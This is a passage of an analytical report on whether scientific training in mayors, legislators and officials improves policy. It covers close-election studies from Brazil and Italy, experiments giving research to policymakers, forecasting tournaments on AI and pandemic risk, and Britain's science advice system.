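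The figure for public transport is impossible, because a town either restricted its buses or did not, and the share of towns that did cannot rise by 116 percentage points. The cause need not be an arithmetical mistake, since a straight line fitted to a few scattered points can easily go beyond the possible range. But the sizes of these estimates cannot be taken literally.

The raw averages point the other way, with 15 more deaths per 100,000 under STEM mayors. This does not show that STEM mayors did harm, because the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17) and the averages include landslide elections, which leaves them open to the selection effects that the method is designed to avoid. But the averages give no hint of a benefit large enough to eliminate every death in an average town.

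#### Why a small study can produce a huge effect

The preferred estimate uses only the 35 towns with margins below about 7.5 percentage points. It also adjusts for differences between Brazilian states, which leaves even less information for estimating the effect. The standard error is about 40, so the data are compatible with roughly 25 to 181 fewer deaths per 100,000.

Small studies that find a statistically significant effect tend to exaggerate it. Suppose STEM mayors really prevented 10 deaths per 100,000. With a standard error of 40, an estimate has to reach about 78 to be significant. Any study of this size that detected the benefit would therefore estimate it at nearly eight times its true size or more.

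The result also depends on which elections count as close. It loses statistical significance when Dos Passos and Cubillos count only margins below about 3 points, and also when they include margins of around 15 points. They argue that the narrow range contains too few towns and the wide range contains towns that are too different. Both explanations are reasonable, but the finding deserves less confidence than if it held across all these ranges.

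#### Who counted as a scientist

To count as STEM, a candidate needed both a STEM degree and at least six months in a STEM job. The researchers identified the jobs from government employment records. No public list of degrees existed, so they searched a website that collects public information about individuals, then candidates' social media profiles, and found the degrees of 188 of the 401 candidates. They trained a machine-learning model on those 188 cases to predict whether each of the other 213 candidates had a STEM degree.

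More than half of the classifications are therefore educated guesses. Random mistakes would usually make a real effect look smaller, which is a point in the study's favour. But a town enters the sample only if exactly one of the two leading candidates counts as STEM, so a wrong guess can add or remove a whole town. The main result rests on 35 towns, so a few such mistakes could change it a great deal.

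As a check, Dos Passos and Cubillos repeated the analysis using the occupations candidates declared to the electoral court, and got similar results. Under that definition, STEM mayors were also more left-wing than their rivals. The researchers adjusted for this, but attitudes to Covid restrictions in Brazil followed political lines so closely that the adjustment may not have removed the whole difference.

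The study did not count doctors as STEM, so a doctor who beat an engineer would be in the comparison group, although she probably knew more about infectious disease than he did. Most of the STEM mayors were civil, agricultural or forestry engineers. If the benefit is real, it suggests that scientific training improves judgement well outside a person's own field, contrary to what Collins and Evans would expect. This makes the study more interesting than one of doctors would have been, but it also makes such a large effect harder to believe.

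The study began as Dos Passos's master's dissertation, and its authors presented it at a conference in June 2023. No journal appears to have published it since. Steiw, writing for Dos Passos's university, concedes in *Aluno do Insper mostra como a formação em STEM ajudou no combate* that the research cannot establish that STEM training caused the better results. Dos Passos and Cubillos are more confident that it did, but they do not think their findings call for more scientists as mayors. They suggest that giving research findings directly to current mayors might work as well, an idea that other researchers have tested in an experiment in Brazil.

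### Educated mayors in Italy

The Italian study is much larger. Mattioli and colleagues found 2,545 municipalities where one of the top two candidates had a university degree and the other did not. They did not record what the graduates had studied, so a degree in law counted the same as one in physics.

Mattioli and colleagues also measured deaths more carefully, by using deaths from all causes instead of official Covid deaths. Official counts depend on how many people a town tests, and a well-organised mayor might arrange more tests and so record more deaths. The researchers used a statistical model based on earlier years to predict how many people would have died in each town without the pandemic, and subtracted that number from the actual deaths.

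In the first wave, from 11 March to 5 May 2020, towns with graduate mayors had about 60 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people, or around 65% fewer. They were also 15.5 percentage points less likely to have any excess deaths. In the second wave, from the end of September 2020 to mid-May 2021, the researchers found no clear effect.

The first-wave result passes most of the checks that the Brazilian result fails. There was no effect in the first six weeks of 2020, before the epidemic took hold. The reduction in the death rate remained statistically significant for every margin the researchers tried from 5 to 17 points, and it persisted when they removed the towns with the most extreme death rates.

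One check was less reassuring, because towns that narrowly elected the graduate were slightly less likely to be in the north-west, which includes Bergamo, where the first wave was at its worst. The researchers note that they compared many characteristics, so a small imbalance in one or two could be due to chance. The estimated benefit also grew when they adjusted for other characteristics, although that calculation used a narrower range of winning margins.

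The size of the effect is still surprising, because all of Italy was under the same lockdown from 9 March to 3 May, almost the whole period that the researchers call the first wave. Mayors could close public spaces, require masks and tell residents how to avoid infection, but it is unclear how doing these things better could have prevented two-thirds of the excess deaths. Some of the benefit may have come from what mayors did before the lockdown, since people who died in March had often caught the virus weeks earlier.

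Mattioli and colleagues think that graduates helped most when the emergency was new and central guidance was limited, and that other mayors had learned what to do by the second wave. If they are right, better-educated officials might also help with emerging technologies, where early decisions also have to be made with little guidance. But by the autumn of 2020 the national government was sorting regions into yellow, orange and red zones, each with its own restrictions. Mayors may have made less difference because they had less left to decide, regardless of what any of them had learned.

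### Mayors in ordinary times

Higher education does not always make mayors more effective. *The effects of educated leaders on policy and politics* (Bastos and Sanchez, 2024) examines close elections in Brazil between 2000 and 2008. Highly educated mayors spent public money differently from other mayors but did not achieve better results on a range of measures. The estimates suggest they did worse on local economic growth and children's health. Voters were no more likely to re-elect them.

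Governing in an emergency may take different skills from governing in ordinary times, which would reconcile the Brazilian result with the Italian one. The two countries also differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot settle the question.

Neither study tests knowledge of a particular subject. Nascimento (2023) comes closer in *Destined to Save Lives*, a master's dissertation from Rio de Janeiro, which examines whether towns were healthier under mayors who had worked in health services. Brazil suits this question because its municipalities manage most public health facilities and provide primary care, so mayors have real power over health care. The study covers four rounds of elections from 2004 to 2016 and outcomes from 2005 to 2019.

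Nascimento found no significant reduction in mortality under mayors with health careers. These mayors did not devote significantly more public money to health either, which is a little surprising, since people usually expect politicians to favour their own field. Mayors may have too little control over the budget for their knowledge of health or loyalty to the field to have a measurable effect. Death rates also respond slowly to better primary care, so a Brazilian mayor's four-year term may be too short for an effect to appear. A nurse who is good at treating patients may have no particular skill at running a health system.

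Other research that Nascimento reviews suggests that a politician's background can matter a great deal when it comes with an interest in the outcome. Bragança and Dahis found that Brazilian municipalities had more deforestation and higher carbon emissions when the mayor worked in agriculture. Farmers surely know more about land than most politicians do, so this finding supports the worry about specialists who share interests with the people they regulate.

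The most favourable result for domain knowledge concerns ministers. Jochimsen and Thomasius found that German states ran lower deficits when the finance minister had previous experience in finance. State premiers choose their finance ministers, so the study could not use close elections to isolate the effect of that experience. A premier who had already decided to cut the deficit might well appoint someone with a finance background.

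### How many scientists sit in legislatures

Few British MPs have science degrees. In the Parliament of 2015 to 2017, 93 of the 541 MPs who were graduates (17%) had STEM degrees, according to Myers and Coffé's *MPs with both an educational and occupational background in STEM*. That is about 14% of all MPs. Among British students who graduated in 2019, 46% had studied STEM, though the comparison is a little unfair to MPs because most had attended university decades earlier. Very few of the 93 had trained as researchers. Only two MPs had doctorates in STEM, according to FEBS Network's *Why we need more STEM experts in politics*, a later article by the same researchers.

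The US Congress has even fewer scientists by profession. At the start of 2025 its 541 members included ten engineers, two physicists, two chemists and a geologist, together less than 3% of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025). Twenty members were physicians, and 187, or more than a third, had law degrees.

The British and American figures are not directly comparable. The American list records occupations, so it would miss a senator who studied chemistry and then practised law. It also puts software engineers and computer systems analysts, who may be the most relevant members for AI policy, in a separate list of miscellaneous occupations without counting them.

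Congress will have more scientists from January 2027. Winners of the November 2026 elections include Daniel Biss, who has a doctorate in mathematics from MIT; Jasmine Clark, who teaches biology at Emory University; and Abdul El-Sayed, an epidemiologist and physician, according to *수학·의학·생물학·공학⋯과학자들, 美의회 대거 입성* (김, 2026), a Korean account of New York Times reporting. Most of the newcomers with scientific or medical backgrounds are Democrats who promised to resist the Trump administration's cuts to research. John Cowan, a neurosurgeon who studied physics as an undergraduate, is a Republican.

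Scientific training does not determine a person's party. *It was a big night for doctors to win seats in Congress* (Simmons-Duffin, 2026) reports that most physicians who have served in Congress were Republicans, although Democratic physicians made large gains in 2026. But when scientists run for office because they oppose a government's science policy, any study of their votes will have a strong selection effect.

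### How scientists vote

The political scientist Mark Goodwin tested whether scientifically trained MPs vote differently from other MPs by studying votes on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, a British law on which a difference might be expected. The Act revised Parliament's 1990 rules on fertility treatment and embryo research, allowing some techniques and banning or restricting others. MPs voted on parts of it 20 times, and on some of these questions the parties held free votes, in which leaders did not tell their MPs how to vote.

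Goodwin counted MPs as scientifically trained if they had a degree in a STEM subject, including medicine, or had worked in a scientific, technical or medical job. Of the 649 MPs who could have voted at least once, 54 qualified. He found no difference between their votes and those of other MPs after accounting for party. The Conversation's *Stacking Parliament with scientists isn’t the only way to improve policy*, which describes the study, reports that the scientifically trained MPs were also no more likely to oppose restrictions on research, to vote, or to go against the majority of their party.

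This is some evidence against the fear that scientists in office will protect their own field. The 54 politicians with scientific or medical backgrounds could have used these votes to try to keep research free of restrictions, if that had been their main aim. But most of them were presumably not embryologists, and a chemist may have no more stake in embryo research than a solicitor.

Raymond and Worth note in *Explaining voting behaviour on free votes* that most studies find MPs dividing along party lines even when their leaders leave them free to choose. One possible reason is that MPs identify with their party much as loyal voters do. If so, this leaves little variation for scientific training to explain, and with only 54 scientists in the sample, a small effect would be hard to detect.

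A more fundamental problem with using votes to measure influence is that when scientists persuade other MPs, the two groups vote more alike. Suppose that 50 of 600 MPs are scientists and all of them support an amendment that only 40% of the other MPs favour. The gap between the two groups will be 60 percentage points if the scientists persuade nobody and zero if they persuade everybody. A researcher who looks only at the votes will therefore mistake the first case for the one in which the scientists had influence.

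Something like the second case may have happened in 2008. Before the votes, a parliamentary committee had examined the proposals for an unusually long time, and scientifically trained MPs strongly influenced its recommendations. According to The Conversation, other MPs may have followed the committee's lead, especially on free votes, when their leaders gave them no instructions. Goodwin did not measure persuasion, so his result cannot show whether the scientists had a lot of influence or none.

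### Which subjects they take up

Myers and Coffé looked at an earlier stage, when MPs decide what to propose. They studied private members' bills, which come from MPs who are not ministers, in the 2015 to 2017 Parliament. Few such bills become law, but MPs choose them more freely than they vote on government business, so the bills are a fair guide to what an MP cares about.

MPs with STEM backgrounds were no more likely than others to propose at least one bill on a STEM subject. However, those who had both studied and worked in STEM devoted 35% of their proposals to such subjects, compared with 25% for MPs without that background. These figures are adjusted for party, age, sex, experience and several other factors.

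The difference appeared among MPs who co-sponsored bills, but not among those who presented them. Myers and Coffé suggest that MPs without scientific training may recruit colleagues who have it, to make a bill look more authoritative. In that case the scientist's background does affect what happens in Parliament, but someone else has chosen the subject, and the scientist may or may not have improved the bill.

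Women and men differed more than the headline figures suggest. Among MPs who had studied STEM, 72% of women but only 30% of men were likely to propose at least one STEM bill. The women devoted 39% of their proposals to STEM subjects and the men 12%. Myers and Coffé first wrote that studying STEM made men less likely to take up these subjects, but the later article for the FEBS Network says it had no effect on men.

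One explanation is that women had to be keener on science to overcome the obstacles to studying it. The other, which seems at least as likely, is that so many of the bills were about health. Of the 58 STEM bills, 38 concerned the life sciences, mostly healthcare, and about 13% of the women had worked in the life sciences, compared with 3% of the men. A former nurse proposing a bill on nursing shows that people take an interest in their old profession, but it is little evidence of what a physicist would do with a bill on AI.

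While a committee is still examining a bill, one member who knows the subject can change what the bill covers. By the time it comes to a vote, an MP's expertise can hardly make a difference, because the text is mostly settled, the only choices are yes and no, and the party has usually taken a position.

A biologist on a legislative committee might notice that a bill on DNA screening covers companies that sell DNA but not the benchtop machines that make it. If she explained the omission, the committee might add a clause before the whole House passed the bill. She and a lawyer on the committee would cast the same vote, so a study of votes would not detect her contribution to the text of the law, and neither would a count of bills.

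This makes it plausible that scientists have more influence early on, but Myers and Coffé's results don't show that they use it well. MPs may propose more bills on a subject because they understand it or because they like it. Finding out which would require judging whether the scientists' bills and amendments were better than other MPs'.

An interest in science does not require a science degree. Ledgerwood (2020), in *STEMM in Parliament*, an article for LSE British Politics and Policy, used archived interviews with former MPs and found that their backgrounds did not determine who championed science at Westminster. She also found that scientific careers were hard to combine with running for Parliament, which helps to explain why so few researchers become MPs. Ledgerwood concludes that Parliament would do better to strengthen its scientific advice than to seek more scientist MPs. The interviews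 cannot show that advice would work better, but a legislature can hire advisers on a new technology within months, whereas it has to wait for voters to elect a scientist who knows the subject.

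## Experiments on how policymakers use expertise, and forecasting contests

Advisers can improve a law only if the politicians and officials they advise pay attention to the advice and understand it. Several teams have tested whether they do by giving expert information to policymakers chosen at random. Because of the random choice, ambition or political outlook is unlikely to explain a difference between policymakers who got the information and those who didn't. These experiments are usually weakest in the outcome they measure, because it is much easier to measure what a politician clicks on than what ends up in a law.

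### Getting legislators' attention

In late 2021 a think tank that works on AI emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices to invite them to a webinar. The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff randomly assigned each office one of six messages. The messages gave expert information with fact sheets, a story, or, for a control group, only background on the think tank. Each of these three types had one version that emphasised technological competition and another that emphasised ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

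In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. They concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information, even on a technical subject.

Both percentages are relative, so the effects may be smaller than they sound. Suppose that each type of message went to 2,400 offices and that 3% of the control group engaged. Then 72 offices in the control group would have engaged, compared with 92 of those sent expert information and 96 of those sent a story. An extra 20 offices is a good result for an email, but about 96% of the offices sent expert information would not have engaged with it.

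Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes this as a dilemma, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most.

Stories do not always work. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports that, in email trials about substance use, legislators were more likely to open a fact sheet when the sender described their own experience, but less likely when the sender told someone else's story. The story about Robert Williams was someone else's too, so the effect must also depend on the subject or the sender.

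Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, tested whether briefing legislators on research led them to co-sponsor bills. Co-sponsorship is closer to a decision than a click, which shows only that somebody in the office, possibly an assistant, was curious. Zelizer met about 75 legislators in a southern state and briefed each on four bills, which he picked at random from a list of 16. The briefings produced about one extra co-sponsor for every 20 legislators briefed, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports that the briefings also increased polarisation. Perhaps legislators used the research mainly as a reason to back bills they were already inclined to support.

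*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* found that legislators' beliefs about what proposals would cost were inaccurate and biased, but became more accurate when the legislators read expert research. Legislators largely resembled the public in what they knew and how much they learned.

### Showing research to mayors

Dos Passos and Cubillos, who studied Brazilian mayors during the pandemic, suggested that giving research findings to sitting mayors might work as well as electing scientists. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) had already tested this idea in *How Research Affects Policy*, using research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes.

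The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session. The presenter explained what an impact evaluation is, summarised trials in which reminder letters had increased tax payments, and handed out a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns. About 32% of towns in the control group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by about 10 percentage points.

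Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, and those who did may have been keener than the rest. The researchers therefore compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect of attending. The invitation raised the use of reminders by about 4 points (0.38 × 10.3), and attending raised it by an estimated 10.3 points. The estimate for attending has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 21 points.

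The result is encouraging, but this was an easy case. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and they raise money the mayor can spend. A rule on DNA synthesis costs money and annoys laboratories, and the mayor or minister who adopts it may never see a benefit. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked equally well. If so, the mayors were trusting the organisers and might have trusted bad advice too.

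Mayors with a college education were 15 percentage points more likely to attend, so education may affect whether politicians seek evidence. The researchers found no clear sign that any type of mayor responded more strongly to the session, though the sample was too small to rule out such differences.

#### How much weight they gave to a study

In another experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then use lottery tickets to buy the result of a real study, after which they gave a new estimate. On average, they moved 37% of the way from their first estimate towards the study's result. A mayor who first estimated 0.5 standard deviations and then read a study that found 0.2 would move to about 0.39.

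Officials varied widely around this average. About a quarter did not change their estimates, and 15% moved theirs away from the evidence, although rounding in the questionnaire may account for some of this.

The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but not nearly enough. A study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. If a mayor gave the Jamaican result a weight of 25% and her own prior opinion 75%, the standard statistical rule would give the Colombian result a weight of about 78%, assuming the studies differed only in sample size. The officials' behaviour implies a weight of about 38%. People who have done research should find this kind of judgement easier, and a government could teach it.

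### Teaching officials to read research

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) taught econometrics, the use of statistics to study economic questions, to about 200 officials in Pakistan. The course concentrated on how to tell whether a policy caused a result. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* calls the participants deputy ministers, but they were career officials who had just passed a competitive examination and were still at a training academy.

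Each recruit chose between a self-help book and *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to econometrics. A lottery then assigned the books, giving those who chose econometrics a 60% chance of getting their choice and those who chose self-help an 85% chance. The researchers accounted for these choices, so they did not mistake an interest in statistics for the effect of learning it. Everyone wrote two essays about the assigned book, watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed it in an online workshop.

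Recruits who studied econometrics later scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's assessments of research methods and public policy, enough to move an average recruit to between the 69th and 79th percentile. They were also willing to spend four times as much public money on a randomised trial, and half as much on data that showed only a correlation.

Six months after receiving the books, the recruits chose between two projects for schools in a small town, treating children for parasitic worms or installing computer labs. The researchers recommended the computers so that recruits who wanted to please them would not choose deworming. The recruits then read a summary of a trial in which deworming had raised people's hourly earnings by 13% twenty years later. Among those trained in econometrics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. There was no such shift in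 the self-help group. The trained recruits who switched were those who had expected a smaller benefit than the trial found.

These effects are very large for one book, two essays and a workshop, so they need to be replicated elsewhere. The researchers did not register the trial until December 2022, two years after it began, so the registry entry cannot show which outcomes they originally planned to report (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*). The choice of project was also an exercise, although officials of similar rank faced the same decision for real at the time.

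It is less clear that the trained recruits chose better, because they relied on a single trial whose result might not hold in a town in Balochistan. For an emerging technology there may be no trials at all. Researchers cannot, for example, randomly assign countries to have lax laboratory rules and compare how often epidemics follow. Officials who have learned to value trials might then dismiss the weaker evidence that does exist. Reassuringly, the recruits did not lose respect for qualitative evidence or for the advice of senior officials, but they became much less willing to pay for correlations.

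The experiment still has an advantage over every study that compares officials by their academic degrees, because a lottery decided who received the training. It suggests that a government can teach generalists one important part of scientific thinking within months, though it doesn't show whether they could learn virology as quickly.

### When the data conflict with people's views

People who can read data may still read it unfairly. *Biased Policy Professionals*, by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, reports experiments on staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development, which both employ many economists and other specialists.

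One experiment used the same numbers to ask some people whether a skin cream worked and others whether minimum wage laws reduce poverty. The numbers were easy to misread. In an invented example, 225 of the 300 patients who used the cream recovered, as did 105 of the 125 who did not use it. More cream users recovered, but their recovery rate was lower, at 75% compared with 84% for the other patients.

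About two-thirds of the World Bank staff interpreted the numbers correctly when they were about skin cream, but fewer than half did when they were about minimum wages, according to the Bank's *World Development Report 2015*, which first published some of the results. Staff were more likely to make mistakes when the correct answer contradicted their political views. Many evidently had the skill to do the calculation but did not use it, so more training in statistics might not have helped.

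*The Biases of Policymakers*, an earlier abstract by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, reports that the staff were also more willing to gamble when the researchers described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, and were reluctant to abandon projects on which money had already been spent. A further experiment suggested that discussing a problem with colleagues may reduce some of these biases. In *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, Dercon (2016) warns that the results do not mean that the organisations are biased. Colleagues review most major decisions, but the experiments mostly tested people alone.

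Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and did not find it. The most likely reason is that few people have strong political feelings about the exact effect of preschool programmes on test scores, while many do about the minimum wage.

AI has become a more partisan subject. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 American legislative offices and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Between 2019 and 2022, legislators of both parties often deferred to nonpartisan experts, partly because neither party had settled positions on AI. They did so less often as lobbying became better organised and AI was drawn into older partisan disputes. Only about 2% of the offices contacted answered the survey, so the case studies are the stronger evidence.

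If this pattern holds generally, politicians are most open to expert evidence while a technology is new. But that is also when experts know least about the harm it will do, as Collingridge pointed out.

### Whether experts predict better

Politicians who follow expert advice benefit only if the experts are right. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years testing experts' accuracy, using more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Their forecasts were little more accurate than those of well-read people predicting outside their own specialism, and less accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

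Tetlock later helped run a team in a forecasting tournament funded by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Roughly the best 2% of the team's forecasters kept making unusually accurate predictions, and he called them superforecasters. Most were not specialists in the subjects they predicted. They broke questions into parts, looked up how often similar events had happened and changed their estimates frequently.

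Tetlock's experts predicted elections, wars and economic growth, which is a different sort of judgement from a virologist's opinion of whether a mutation makes a virus more contagious. These findings therefore don't prove that experts are useless, as people often claim. But a government that wants to know whether a technology will become dangerous needs a forecast, and knowledge of the technology may not be enough to make a good one.

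Superforecasters are also a poor stand-in for generalist officials. They have little domain knowledge on most questions, but they were selected for accurate forecasting, which is not how officials are promoted. Some superforecasters also have science degrees.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, compared 89 superforecasters with 80 experts on predicting the worst things that could happen to humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The experts' subjects included AI, biology, nuclear war and climate change. Participants made predictions alone, then debated them in teams, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

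The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The table gives each group's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk.

| Disaster by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
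| Human extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts thought human extinction caused by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction caused by an engineered pathogen about a hundred times as likely. Some of the difference may be because the Institute recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and people who think a danger is negligible rarely make a career of studying it. Biologists who work on vaccines might have given a lower figure.

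Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters did not reach the shared estimate that the organisers hoped would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. Few people changed their minds much in four months, although they had colleagues to argue with and a financial reason to listen. In theories of biased advice, people discount an adviser because they suspect her motives. Here hardly anyone stood to gain from a particular policy, so the disagreement was probably over more basic questions, such as whether the lack of any precedent for a disaster is good evidence that it will not happen.

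A minister who consults both groups will therefore get very different numbers, and putting them in a room together may not narrow the gap.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

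AI was an exception. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts and superforecasters both underestimated its progress, superforecasters by more. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

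A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Superforecasters gave the AI results that came about an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%, according to a summary in the Longterm Wiki. A gap like that can change a decision. In the invented example from section two, where missing a danger is four times as bad as a needless restriction, the minister should restrict a technology if the probability of danger is above 20%. The minister would therefore restrict it if she used the experts' average, but not if she used the superforecasters'.

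This is the best evidence from the tournament that domain knowledge helps with an emerging technology, but it is weaker than it looks, because the AI questions all depended on one trend, the rapid improvement of large language models. A group that expected fast progress would do well on all of them, whether it understood the technology or was just enthusiastic about it. The two groups did equally well overall, which also implies that the superforecasters did better on some of the other subjects.

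Accuracy on these questions also doesn't show who is right about disasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance of some catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 97.2% by the experts' estimate and 98.8% by the superforecasters', so ten years without one would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates. Test scores, by contrast, come out every few months, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes in predicting them.

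People who are good at predicting AI systems' test scores may still be bad at predicting the systems' effects. Whether a capable AI system causes a catastrophe depends on who uses it, what safeguards companies build and how governments respond, and AI researchers specialize in only part of that.

### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year for 15 years.

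In spring 2026 the panel predicted when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The superforecasters, who had been much more sceptical than the experts about AI progress in 2022, now expected this milestone slightly sooner. They may have learned from their earlier mistakes, but the reversal may not mean much, because the question was new and the experts were different people from those in 2022.

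Murphy and colleagues found that the experts disagreed widely, and that the great majority of their forecasts fell far short of the predictions made by AI company leaders. The answer a minister gets from "the experts" on AI will therefore depend on whether they work in a university or run a company. Company leaders have seen unreleased models, but they also have a financial interest in selling shares in their companies.

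Summaries of such surveys need careful reading. One early question asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then revised its report after critics objected (as discussed under its *Introducing LEAP*). In February 2026 the panel also predicted when AI would overtake superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting test. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the Institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more confident in AI than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

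### From a forecast to a rule

Even with a perfect estimate of a danger, a minister deciding what to do about it would need to know how much a particular rule would reduce the danger and what drawbacks the rule would have.

The Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. Adding compulsory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models lowered it to 0.4%.

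If these numbers are right, the safeguards would prevent about one such epidemic per century (1.5% minus 0.4% is 1.1% a year), which a minister can weigh against the burden on laboratories. But on a related question, most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, and tests soon showed that a model had already done so.

Biologists know how viruses spread and what screening software can detect, but they are not necessarily good at judging how many customers will find a way round a rule. Officials who have enforced similar rules may know more about that, but neither the tournament nor this survey was designed to include them. Before adopting a rule, a ministry could easily ask its scientists, its inspectors and a few skilled outside forecasters to predict things it can check within a year or two, such as how many suppliers will comply and how many harmless orders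 they will delay. Over time it would learn whose judgement to trust on which questions, although it could never check the predictions about rules it rejected.

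## Science advisers, assessment offices and fellowships

A government that can't fill its policy teams with scientists can still provide its generalists with expert advice by appointing senior scientists to advise ministers, funding an office that explains technology to legislators, or bringing specialists into policy teams for a year or two. Britain depends heavily on its science advisers. The US Congress closed its technology assessment office in 1995 and now borrows many of its specialists from outside programmes.

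### Britain's chief scientific advisers

Harold Wilson's government appointed the first chief scientific adviser, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in 1964. The adviser has the same rank as the officials who run departments, and leads the Government Office for Science. Most departments also have their own adviser. *Science Advice in the UK* (Hopkins, Foxen and colleagues, 2021) describes a network covering 22 departments and administrations, which one interviewee called "the Rolls Royce of science advice". The report's admiring tone is unsurprising, since a British embassy commissioned it to explain the system to other governments.

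In an emergency, the chief adviser convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). It has no permanent members, so the adviser can choose scientists to suit the crisis. SAGE gives ministers a single agreed account of the science but has no power to make policy. During the Covid-19 pandemic it met 105 times and drew on more than 350 scientists, most of them unpaid.

Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on a few influential individuals, and the pandemic soon showed the danger of this. Wales's invitation to SAGE's first meeting, in January 2020, went to an adviser whose job did not cover health. He did not attend, and nobody represented the Welsh government until 11 February. In Northern Ireland, the health department's chief scientific adviser was ill from mid-February to late March, and there was no group to interpret SAGE's papers until he set one up on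 27 April.

### Questions that nobody asked

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that ministers, officials and scientists had made the same mistakes in preparing for a pandemic. They thought the country was well prepared, planned only for influenza, and did not consider in advance whether measures such as lockdowns would work.

The government had plenty of scientists to consult, and one former official complained of an "explosion of committees". But the committees mostly answered the questions that the health department sent them. Wendy Barclay, a virologist who sat on the committee for new respiratory viruses, said that ministers and officials filled its agenda and left no time for the unexpected. The chair of the vaccine committee could not recall the department ever asking the committee about pandemics other than influenza. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical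 officer, said he would have been very surprised if, between emergencies, a scientific committee had raised the idea of lockdowns without a senior politician asking it to.

Ministers and officials therefore had to know some science before they could ask for the advice they needed. To remedy this, Whitty suggests that committees spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on their own. The Inquiry sided with him over Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chair of the respiratory virus committee, who thinks an advisory body should keep to its brief. Van-Tam's approach stops unelected scientists from setting the agenda, but it leaves nobody to point out questions the government has missed.

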